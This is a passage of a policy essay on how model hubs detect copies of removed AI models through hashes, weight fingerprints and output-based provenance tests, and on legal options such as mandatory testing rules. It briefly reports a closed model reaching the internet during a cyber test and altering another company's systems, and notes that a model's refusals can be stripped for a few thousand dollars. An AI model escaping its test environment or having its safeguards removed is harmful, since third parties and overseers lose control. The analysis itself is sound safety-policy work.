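Hashes work better for adapters, which are so small that people have little reason to compress them. 404 Media used hashes to find Civitai's banned models on Hugging Face despite their new names, and Hugging Face could have run the same search.

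Civitai uses hashes to keep out models made to generate child sexual abuse material. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a report from the child protection organisation Thorn, describes the procedure. After verifying a user's report about such a model, Civitai removes the model, adds its hash to an internal list and blocks later uploads of the same file. A daily job looks for copies already on the site. Civitai reported 380 blocked uploads and 258 removals by April 2025.

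Thorn did not check these numbers, and they are not quite consistent. Thorn's page of earlier summaries (2025) lists more than 400 blocked uploads by October 2024. A running total can't fall, so one figure must be wrong or count something different. Either figure suggests that people try to upload the same file again, but neither can include altered copies that Civitai failed to recognise.

### A fingerprint computed from weights

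Before training a model, a developer fills it with random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers develop different internal units in a different order, even if they learn from the same text. People who modify an existing model normally leave its units in place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this difference:

1. Take the same layer from both models. Each row in its grid of weights belongs to one internal unit.
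2. Compare every row of the first grid with every row of the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. Check whether the pairing follows the original order, with row 1 matched to row 1, row 2 to row 2 and so on.
4. Calculate how likely such an orderly pairing would be if the models were unrelated, and combine the results for all layers.

The third step uses a standard measure of agreement between two orderings:

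r = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (h(h² - 1))

Here h is the number of rows and d is the distance between a row's position and its partner's. With four rows, a pairing in perfect order gives r = 1. If rows 1 to 4 pair with rows 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 10, so r is 0. The layers in a 7-billion-weight Llama model have about 11,000 rows, so even modest order is very unlikely to arise by chance.

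Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of models that can be formed from 21 models with this design. For each of the 69 related pairs, the probability of such an orderly pairing by chance was below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could normally store. For four models unrelated to Llama 2, the probability ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The related models included one whose developers had continued training Llama 2 for more than a third as long as its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu, the model leaked from Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

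Zhu and colleagues proved that the test gives false alarms at exactly the rate the user chooses, if the models share a design and at least one had ordinary training. A second version works across different designs but has no such proof. Its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, and its results for every related pair were close to 0. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to check whether this version would wrongly identify them as related. The lowest result across four stages of training was 0.027, far too high to count as a match at a strict threshold.

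A small sample of a model's weights may be enough to recognise a copy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model instead of about 15 GB. The tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each grid of weights, at positions fixed in advance, so it samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. It then measures the similarity of the samples, from about 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones, and combines this with three other measurements into a probability. It reports a match at a probability of 0.90 or above and leaves the question open between 0.50 and 0.90.

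This tool recognises many of the quantised copies that hashes miss. When Bin Adil and Aamir ran it on a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, the copy's similarity was 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. They also tested 13 derived models against eight possible parents. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairs, though one of these pairs reached 0.66, inside the range that they describe as empty. They left two more models out of the score, and the tool could not confirm the parent of either, so it recognised 13 of 15 in total. One of these two was a quantised copy in a format the tool can't yet unpack.

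The tool takes about two minutes per model and needs no special hardware. Fingerprinting 3 million models would take 100,000 machine-hours, or six weeks on 100 machines, and a hub with the files on its own disks could probably do it faster. The fingerprints would fill 4.5 TB at about 1.5 MB each, and Hugging Face could afford both the computing and the storage.

### Relatives that a hub wants to keep

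These tests show that two models are related, which would have been enough for Meta in 2023, when it objected to every public copy of LLaMA. To remove an uncensored model, a hub must also distinguish it from the official parent and harmless derivatives, which the hub legitimately hosts. A fingerprint of the modified GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed would probably also match the official GLM-5.3 and most other versions of it.

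Bin Adil and Aamir warn that the rounding in four-bit quantisation changes a model about as much as light further training does. Even a close comparison may therefore fail to distinguish a quantised copy of a banned modification from a quantised copy of the official model.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, try to work out which model was derived from which by adding a third related model to the comparison. If each model is a point in space, further training usually moves two children of one parent in different directions, so the lines from the parent to its children meet at roughly a right angle. The angle at each child, between the lines to the parent and to the other child, is narrower, and is 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. The model with the widest angle is therefore probably the parent.

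This method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs in an evaluation on 176 language models from 16 families. The whole evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor. The method was less accurate at telling parent–child pairs from sibling pairs, averaging 82.4% over the two kinds. A hub that used it to separate descendants of a banned model from that model's siblings could expect to misclassify more than one in six.

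In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models. They found that the overall size pattern of the weights separates unrelated families, and that the directions in which the weights vary help distinguish models with a common base.

### A fingerprint computed from outputs

A hub has the weights of every model it hosts, but someone investigating an online service can see only the model's answers. OctoAI, for example, ran WizardLM-2 under a name that did not mention WizardLM-2.

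Simply measuring how alike two models' answers are can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which derives from Llama 2, was less like Llama 2 in its outputs than two independently trained models were. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore compare the suspect with unrelated models as well:

1. Choose short pieces of text with no obvious next word, so not "To be or not to".
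2. Have every model supply the next token, which is a word or part of one.
3. Count how often the suspect and the possible parent give the same token.
4. Count how often the suspect agrees with each of several unrelated models, the controls.
5. Accept the parent only if its agreement is higher than every control's by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 20,000 tries with 3,000 prompts, but about once in nine with 300, so the smaller test would not accept the possible parent as the actual one.

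Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. Using 3,000 prompts per model, they detected 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the matches they reported were correct. They got similar results with only 500 prompts per model by choosing the prompts more carefully.

In the set of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models detected from 56% to 77%. However, the share of matches that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because the test also began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. Good controls mattered more than extra prompts. With only four controls, chosen at random, the share of matches that were correct dropped to 55% in one set of models and below 10% in the other.

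Other results depend heavily on the task. Li and colleagues reran the test on their own models and found 91.25% of 160 related pairs. Their figures imply one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tried the harder task of assigning 163 models to families from their outputs alone, and got 59.5% right, against 18.4% by chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) measured two methods for checking whether a paid service runs the model it advertises. One had a false-alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions, while the other had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

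The newest method changes each prompt slightly and compares how two models' answers shift. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that it beat earlier methods that need no training on LeaFBench, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as a benchmark of 149 models built from seven base models. But *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which takes a similar approach, still lists distinguishing models of the same family as an important challenge.

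### False alarms on a hub with 3 million models

A test can catch every copy if its threshold is loose enough, but then it also flags unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares the internal activity of models as they process text. At a threshold that caught all 36 derivatives of Llama 2 7B, its figures imply that the test also flagged 8 of 33 unrelated models.

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found | False alarms |
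|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 69 of 69 | None in 141, at a strict threshold |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Sampled weights | 13 of 13 | None in 107 |
| *AttnDiff* | Internal activity | 36 of 36 | 8 in 33 |
| Nikolić and colleagues, rerun by Li and colleagues | Outputs | 146 of 160 | 1 in 2,400 |

A false alarm rate of one in 2,400 still produces many false alarms on a large hub. Suppose a hub with 3 million models removes one and uses this test to look for copies. The test will flag about 1,250 unrelated models. If the hub has 30 real copies and the test finds 27 of them, only about 2% of the flagged models are copies. A moderator who spent five minutes on each flagged model would need 106 hours to check them all. If the hub deleted every flagged model automatically, it would remove 46 unrelated models for every copy. Searching for copies of 100 removed models would produce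 about 125,000 false alarms.

A perfect score on a small test also gives little reassurance. If a tool raises no false alarms in 107 comparisons, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 3 million models, that rate would produce more than 80,000 false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues' first test has a more dependable false-alarm rate because the rate comes from a proof. If a hub acted only on results with less than a one-in-a-billion probability of arising by chance, it could expect 0.003 false alarms in 3 million comparisons. All 69 related pairs were far below that threshold. The proof doesn't cover models of different designs, for which the hub would have to rely on the second version, which was tested on 141 unrelated pairs. A sensible procedure would be to screen every upload with a test that needs little computing, such as modelDNA,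 run the stricter test on whatever it flags, and have a person check the remaining matches before the hub removes anything.

### Shared lists of removed models

Even a hub that recognised every copy of a model could keep that model off only its own site. Wang and colleagues, who took a census of restricted-use image models on eight hubs, propose that hubs share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules, track mirrored copies and tell each other about removals.

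In the earlier example of three hubs that each have a 90% chance of removing all their copies, one shared decision would cut the model's chance of survival from 27% to 10%.

Sharing a list of removed files between hubs is technically easy. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of 5,000 files would be smaller than a typical photograph. The same number of modelDNA fingerprints would take up about 7.5 GB. A model can't be rebuilt from either, so hubs could exchange them without passing on illegal material. They would have to agree on the type of hash and record a reason, a date and the checker's name for each entry. They would also need a way to handle appeals and correct every hub's copy of the list afterwards.

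Agreeing on who decides what goes on the list is harder. A specialist organisation could decide for models made to generate child sexual abuse material, because the material is illegal in most countries and no major hub wants it. For other models, the hubs' rules conflict, as those of ModelScope and Hugging Face do on political misinformation. If one hub's removals automatically applied to the others, the strictest hub would in effect set the rules for all of them. Each hub could instead receive the reason for a removal and make its own decision, but some of the benefit of sharing a list would be lost.

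Sharing would also spread mistakes. At present, if one hub wrongly removes a model, its developer can post it on another. With an automatic shared list, the model would disappear from all of them. If 1% of a list's 5,000 entries were wrong, the hubs would wrongly remove 50 models. A wrong fingerprint could do more damage than a wrong hash, because it could remove a whole family of derivatives instead of one exact file. Hubs also cannot assume that whoever requests a removal has checked every item, since Meta's agent had looked at only a sample of the copied LLaMA download scripts.

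Thorn maintains a limited list of this kind, containing hashes of models verified as optimised for creating child sexual abuse material. According to Portnoff and Simpson, the image-generation company Invoke checks the models that customers upload against this list. By April 2025 its online service had found no matches. This may mean that nobody tried to upload a listed model, or that people uploaded only altered copies. Invoke also differs from a hub because it doesn't distribute customers' models to other people.

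No hub appears to exchange lists of removed models with other hubs, and Civitai describes its own list as internal. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, offers AI companies a much better-known hash list, but it covers images and videos, according to IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*. In December, Thorn (2025) announced a child safety protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, for both developers and model hosting services. The protocol could give hubs a common starting point on child safety, the one category on which they already agree.

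### How a user can check an unofficial copy

Someone who downloads a withdrawn model from a stranger has a similar problem, since they need to know whether it is that model. They can identify an unaltered copy by comparing its hash with the one the original developer published. But they need to get the published hash from a source they trust, and deleting a repository usually removes its hashes too. A torrent's checksums, including those on Pirate Face, show only that the user received the file that the torrent's creator packaged.

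A quantised copy made by someone else usually has no official hash. A fingerprint can show that the copy derives from the right model, but not that nobody has changed its behaviour. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, the tool labelled a further-trained version of Llama 2 a quantised copy, as the training had changed the model so little that the similarity was 0.9998.

Neither check covers the other files in a repository, which can be more dangerous than the weights. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a fake copy of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released in April for finding personal information in text. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to start the model with a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and the chat service Discord. The script would have done the same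 damage even if the weights had been genuine and their hash had matched.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number to make the fake look trustworthy. Hugging Face then disabled it. The security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with similar scripts, most of them disguised as compressed or modified versions of well-known models.

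All of this happened on the largest official hub, where users could still check the account name against OpenAI's own page. After a model is removed, there is no official page to compare with, and people expect copies to come from accounts they don't know. Users also get used to downloading from unfamiliar accounts when they look for modified models. Faisal reported in November 2026 that five such "uncensored" models contained a Windows trojan.

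The risk of malware probably puts some people off unofficial copies, which adds to the effect of a removal. That risk also harms researchers and companies that have a legitimate reason to keep using a model. A developer could protect them by publishing signed hashes on a separate site that stays online after the model is removed. But if the developer withdrew the model because it was dangerous, the same hashes would help everyone else confirm that their copies were genuine.

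## What a legal duty on platforms could reach

A hub may choose to host a dangerous model even if it can recognise every copy. A government could remove that choice by requiring hubs to host only models that an approved tester has examined before release. The United States, the EU and the UK have no such rule for open weights, so nobody can measure its effect. But existing statutes and the limits of each country's jurisdiction suggest whom it could bind and which copies it would miss.

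### What hosts have to do now

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a host from damages for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. A host can ignore the notice, but it then loses this protection and may have to defend itself in court, so most hosts remove the material first. The Act doesn't require hosts to search for other copies. It also doesn't help a safety regulator, because a model can fail every safety test without infringing copyright.

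The EU's Digital Services Act applies to any host with users in the EU, including American hosts, and covers all illegal content. A host must let people report such content, act promptly once it knows about it, and give the uploader reasons for a removal. But content is illegal only if another EU or national law prohibits it, so an untested model would not be illegal until a law banned it.

The same Act stops governments from making hosts monitor everything their users store, but it might still allow a duty to ask uploaders of certain models for a test certificate. The Act already requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's identity before letting the trader sell anything, and a certificate check would work in much the same way.

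The EU's AI Act puts its duties on developers rather than on the hubs that host their models. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer has to evaluate the model and reduce those risks, even if it publishes the weights. The European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Hubs have no duty to check whether the developer has done the evaluation.

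Gorwa and Veale described this gap in January 2024, writing that hubs "fall through the cracks" of both platform regulation and AI regulation. They also explained why hubs are harder to regulate than sites for pictures or videos. A model can contain content, because it may have memorised text or images from its training data, but it is also a tool whose effects depend on how people use it. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but can learn almost nothing by looking at a weights file. An outside test would therefore give the hub information that ordinary moderation can't. This is a good argument for regulating through hubs, as long as someone other than the hub does the testing.

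The UK has gone further for one kind of model. Its Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in February 2025, criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because the offence includes possession, it covers files on people's own disks, which no hub can delete. It doesn't cover a general image model that can also produce such images. The government later added a power to authorise organisations to test models for this capability, since a tester who generated illegal images could otherwise be committing a crime. A broader testing rule would need a similar exception.

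### What a testing rule would have to define

A hosting rule would have the most effect if the United States adopted it, because Hugging Face is an American company.

Lawmakers would first have to decide which models need a test. Hugging Face has grown by an average of about 2,500 models a day since October 2023. If each test took one person a day, testing them all would require about 2,500 people working every day. The rule would therefore need a threshold, such as a minimum amount of training compute, and most uploads would fall below it.

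Modified versions are harder to deal with. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a possible definition of them in the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027. The bill would stop the Defense Department from using certain Chinese models and any "derivative models" substantially derived from them, including by further training, quantisation or merging. A hub could use the same definition to decide which uploads count as versions of a tested model. But if every derivative inherited its parent's certificate, the hub would admit an uncensored copy of a model that had passed its test by refusing to answer. Testing each derivative separately would add thousands of models to the queue.

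A better solution would be for testers to remove the model's refusals themselves and measure what it can do without them, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) jointly put the cost of stripping that model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing, which a testing body could afford. A certificate based on such a test could also cover uncensored copies, but not a version that somebody had trained to be better at cyberattacks.

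The rule would also need to set a pass mark, because a hub that only had to see proof of testing could host a model that had failed. The table assumes that a model must pass.

| Case | Whom the US could order to act | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named US developer | The developer and US hubs | Nothing, because there is no public copy yet | Any leaked copies |
| Chinese developer that publishes first on ModelScope | US hubs | Copies on US hubs | The original, and copies in other countries |
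| Anonymous uploader with a torrent | Seeders and perhaps listing sites within US jurisdiction | Some listings and seeders | The torrent, if others keep seeding |
| Model found untested after a week on a US hub | The hub, and the developer if known | The page and any copies the hub recognises | Users' copies, other hubs and torrents |

### A named developer at home

A legal duty is easiest to enforce against a US company, which has an office, customers and money to lose. A regulator can threaten the company with a fine before anyone outside it has the weights, and the hub can then check again by asking at upload for a certificate that the model has been tested. If Hugging Face had asked Microsoft for one in 2024, WizardLM-2 would not have gone online untested.

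If a rule applied only to hubs, a developer could post a magnet link instead, as Mistral did. To prevent this, the law would have to cover the developer's decision to release the weights by any route, with the duty on hubs as a backup.

US policy has so far moved in the opposite direction. The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for the most advanced models, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models made by US companies. The White House doesn't plan to publish its details.

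MacCarthy (2026) criticised this exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, using an example from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, Muse Spark 1.2 would get less government scrutiny than 1.1, which Meta can switch off, even though Meta could never recall the published weights.

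### A developer that publishes abroad

If a Chinese company posts a new model on ModelScope, the United States can order Hugging Face not to host it, but it can't realistically order Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, to take down the original in China. An American whose software supports both hubs could still download the model after changing one setting.

Sanctions on the developer don't solve this problem. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the US Entity List, which restricts what other companies may export to it but doesn't stop anyone from downloading what it releases. The two House committees noted that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were still public, even though government testers had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

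JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, asked how a ban on Chinese open models would apply to three awkward cases: an American company that runs one on its own servers, a US start-up that improves one, and a modified version hosted in Europe. The answers under a hosting rule would be fairly clear. The first company could keep using the model, because it isn't distributing it. The start-up could use its improved version, but would need a certificate before posting it on a US hub. The European host could offer its version unless it also did business in the United States.

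This rule would also affect people outside America. If Hugging Face had to refuse a model, a researcher in Germany who relied on the site would lose the model's page, with no say in the decision. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The four cases suggest that the US could implement a ban on hosting by American companies but not a ban on access. A more effective hosting ban would give other countries more reason to build their own hubs, which would weaken the next ban.

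MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the main limit on a legal duty and proposes two remedies. The US could require safety testing for any model sold in its market, whether foreign or domestic, open or closed. It could also agree on common controls with China, since the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. A developer that gives its model away may care less about the US market than one that sells access, but Z.ai and Moonshot do both.

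Some foreign developers test their models anyway. Ding and Anderson reported that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Anthropic's later experiments with the same model produced working attacks on Chrome. A US hub would therefore have to know what a foreign test measured, and who set the pass mark, before it accepted the result.

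### An anonymous uploader

Regulators can't summon the unknown uploader of an anonymous torrent, but they could pursue the seeders. Members of a swarm connect to each other directly, so an investigator who joins can see their IP addresses and ask a court to make internet providers identify the customers. Record and film companies have used this method for years. It works badly against people who use a VPN or live in uncooperative countries, and it needs a law that makes sharing the file illegal, which a rule about what hubs may host would not do.

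A legal duty on platforms would not necessarily cover Pirate Face and other sites that list models without storing them. Lawmakers would have to extend the rule to linking, which raises harder free speech questions because a link is plainly information. The extended rule would also be difficult to draft without covering journalists and researchers.

Even so, a duty on hubs would hinder the torrent indirectly. Under their current rules, Pirate Face and LibreAGI could not list a model that Hugging Face had refused, so the model would remain available only as long as people kept seeding it.

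### A model found untested after a week

By the time anyone notices the missing test, the model may already be popular. A model in as much demand as Qwen3.8-27B would have about 1.7 million downloads after a week, many of them automatic. The regulator could order the hub to disable the page and any copies the hub can recognise, and order the developer to have the model tested. The model could return to the hub if it passed, but if it failed, the regulator would be in much the same position as Meta after the LLaMA leak, with copies still on other hosts and on users' disks.

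Faster checks would help only a little. The US national security think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That would be much faster than current practice. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and government evaluators published their view of it in July, according to the National Law Review. But a home user with a 200 Mbit/s connection can download DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 GB, in eight and a half hours, well before a 72-hour assessment would be due.

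A legal duty could make a later recall more effective by requiring platforms to gate downloads for the first few weeks after release. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would have a list of people who had downloaded it from the official page. Most companies would probably delete it when told to, but someone who wanted it for an attack would not. A gate would also slow the first re-uploads, though it took only one recipient to leak LLaMA.

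### The options considered in Washington

The US government's own proposals have focused more on China than on testing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option.

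The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that officials could put Chinese AI companies on a sanctions list, issue security warnings, or use an executive order to impose security requirements and legal liability on US companies that host Chinese models.

Liability for hosts would resemble the hypothetical rule, but it would depend on a model's origin instead of its test results. A host could be sued over a Chinese model that had passed every test, yet keep an untested American model up. Hosts would also have to worry about derivatives. Qwen, Alibaba's model family, is the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. A cautious hub might remove every Qwen derivative, including thousands of harmless ones, because it would earn little from hosting a free model and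 could lose heavily in court.

An executive order would also need a legal basis. US sanctions law gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions but exempts "informational materials". In 2020, courts relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's first restrictions on TikTok, and a hub could argue that it covers published weights too. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that an agency's authority to constrain dangerous AI has to come from Congress anyway.

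Zhou reported that by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models from the commercial market nor put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was focusing instead on government procurement. In November, the House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Neither procurement rules nor these bans would stop Hugging Face from hosting the models for everyone else.

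### Where export controls can work

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, and they have already proved powerful against closed models. One order, an unpublished letter, required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1.

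A letter could not have done that to a model already on thousands of disks. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. One chokepoint is the release, if a government can act before it happens. Cloud companies could be another, at least for models too large to run at home.

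The best-known attempt to control model weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule did not cover open models because it excluded "published" weights, which export law defines as those made available to the public without restrictions on sharing. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights.

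The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but left its text in force. In November 2026 it issued a new rule that formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and restricts foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule had not taken effect by November 18 because the government had not yet published it in the Federal Register. The rule may make it harder for Chinese companies to train their next models, but it contains nothing for US hubs to check when someone uploads a finished model's weights.

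### Would a testing rule violate free speech?

If a law required US hubs to refuse certain models, anyone whose model was refused could argue that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before people may publish.

Encryption software provides a precedent. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get an export licence before publishing his source code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

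Programmers read source code to learn how someone else solved a problem, but nobody can learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on this ground that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Regulators who relied only on the argument that weights are unprotected could lose in court if a judge treated the restriction as a prior restraint.

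Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that because it is unclear whether weights are speech, any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In 1965, the Supreme Court set out what these require in a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide quickly, prove its case and leave the final decision to a court. A testing rule could similarly give testers a deadline, such as 30 days, and let the model go online if they missed it.

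It also matters why a rule excludes a model. Excluding models that can find and exploit flaws in a web browser would restrict a dangerous ability, but excluding GPT-4chan for its hateful answers would come much closer to censoring opinions, and American law protects most hateful speech. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Hugging Face could block GPT-4chan, but a government that ordered the same removal would have a much harder time in court.

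### Testing without a ban

Few people in the 2026 dispute openly asked for a complete ban on open weights. Participants disagreed about whether any lesser restriction would amount to one.

The industry letter of July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. It adds that open models let many more people look for weaknesses and that competition from them keeps prices down.

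OpenAI and Google didn't sign the letter at first but joined within days, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 230 signatories by September. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms, but they also support rigorous evaluation. A company could therefore support the letter and still accept a narrow testing rule. Many signatories would probably object, though, to a rule that kept untested models offline until someone proved them safe.

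Schnapper-Casteras is more sceptical of rules about models themselves and wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code". He would have the government prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, limit access to advanced chips, and decline to buy models it doesn't trust. He also says restrictions would burden small companies. The start-up investor Y Combinator cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

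This argument works well against the reasons that officials gave in July. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that, by the government's own account, the misconduct involved smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American models. Deleting the finished model from a hub would punish its users for something its developer did. The argument is weaker against a safety test. Prosecution comes after someone has misused a model, and the case for testing depends on harms that people would much rather prevent, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids.

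Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open-weight models and has called unrestricted models a public good, but he wants mandatory safety testing, controls on chips and action against distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. In principle, mandatory testing could apply one standard to open and closed models and leave the great majority of models on Hugging Face alone. It would put the burden on the few companies that can afford to train the most capable systems, while they can still decide not to publish them.

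The newspaper objects that these remedies favour companies that already own large amounts of computing power, and Anthropic sells closed models. A more fundamental problem is that a testing rule could become a ban on the best open models. Anthropic says it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If that is right, the best open models would soon start failing the test. Whoever sets the pass mark would have to decide whether that is acceptable, by weighing the damage such a model would do against how much it would help defenders.

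The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a reward instead of a duty. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, and they would get it in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This could increase the number of tested American models. It could also avoid much of the free speech problem, because labs would join by choice. It would do nothing about foreign or anonymous developers, except perhaps give users a tested alternative to their models.

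### "It will leak anyway"

The most common objection to all of these rules is that someone will always have a copy. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers". On this view, foreign attackers would still download the files, so a ban would heavily burden honest users and have no benefits.

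MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument about guns. Governments also prohibit copyright infringement and child abuse images, though both persist. Such laws can reduce how many people get something, delay those who do, and deter businesses from offering it. But MacCarthy overstates his case when he writes that bad actors would have to use a platform like Hugging Face or a large cloud company. They could use ModelScope or a torrent, and many models run on a laptop. His claim is closer to the truth for the largest models, which need expensive hardware that most people can only rent.

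The evidence is strongest that a legal duty could deter companies. Stanford withheld the weights of Alpaca while it negotiated with Meta, even though LLaMA was available by torrent. In 2026 the threat of regulation influenced Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the company told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor may have had other reasons, since its owner, SpaceX, develops a competing family of models.

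Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that the government would rely on this effect, The Decoder reports. He wrote that it could create just enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies back off, but that start-ups would move to "sketchier providers" if the risk also scared away the big cloud companies. Deterrence can therefore push some users towards hosts that are less likely to test a model or remove it. It also has the most effect on established businesses, which are the least likely to misuse a model deliberately. It improves safety more when it stops a website from selling a dangerous model's abilities to people who couldn't run the model themselves.

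Reasonable evidence suggests that removals can reduce reach, but mainly for obscure models and casual users. After Civitai's ban, a reporter found public copies of only about one in ten deleted models. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for a famous language model. A legal duty could extend such a ban to every hub in a country at once.

How long a platform can delay a model's spread depends almost entirely on whether it acts before or after release. Meta's quickest action against LLaMA delayed Presser's followers by about an hour and a half. A refusal before release could in theory hold a model back for as long as the test takes, or permanently if the model fails, but there is no case from which to measure this. Even a few months could be valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according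 to Uren. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find and repair the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit.
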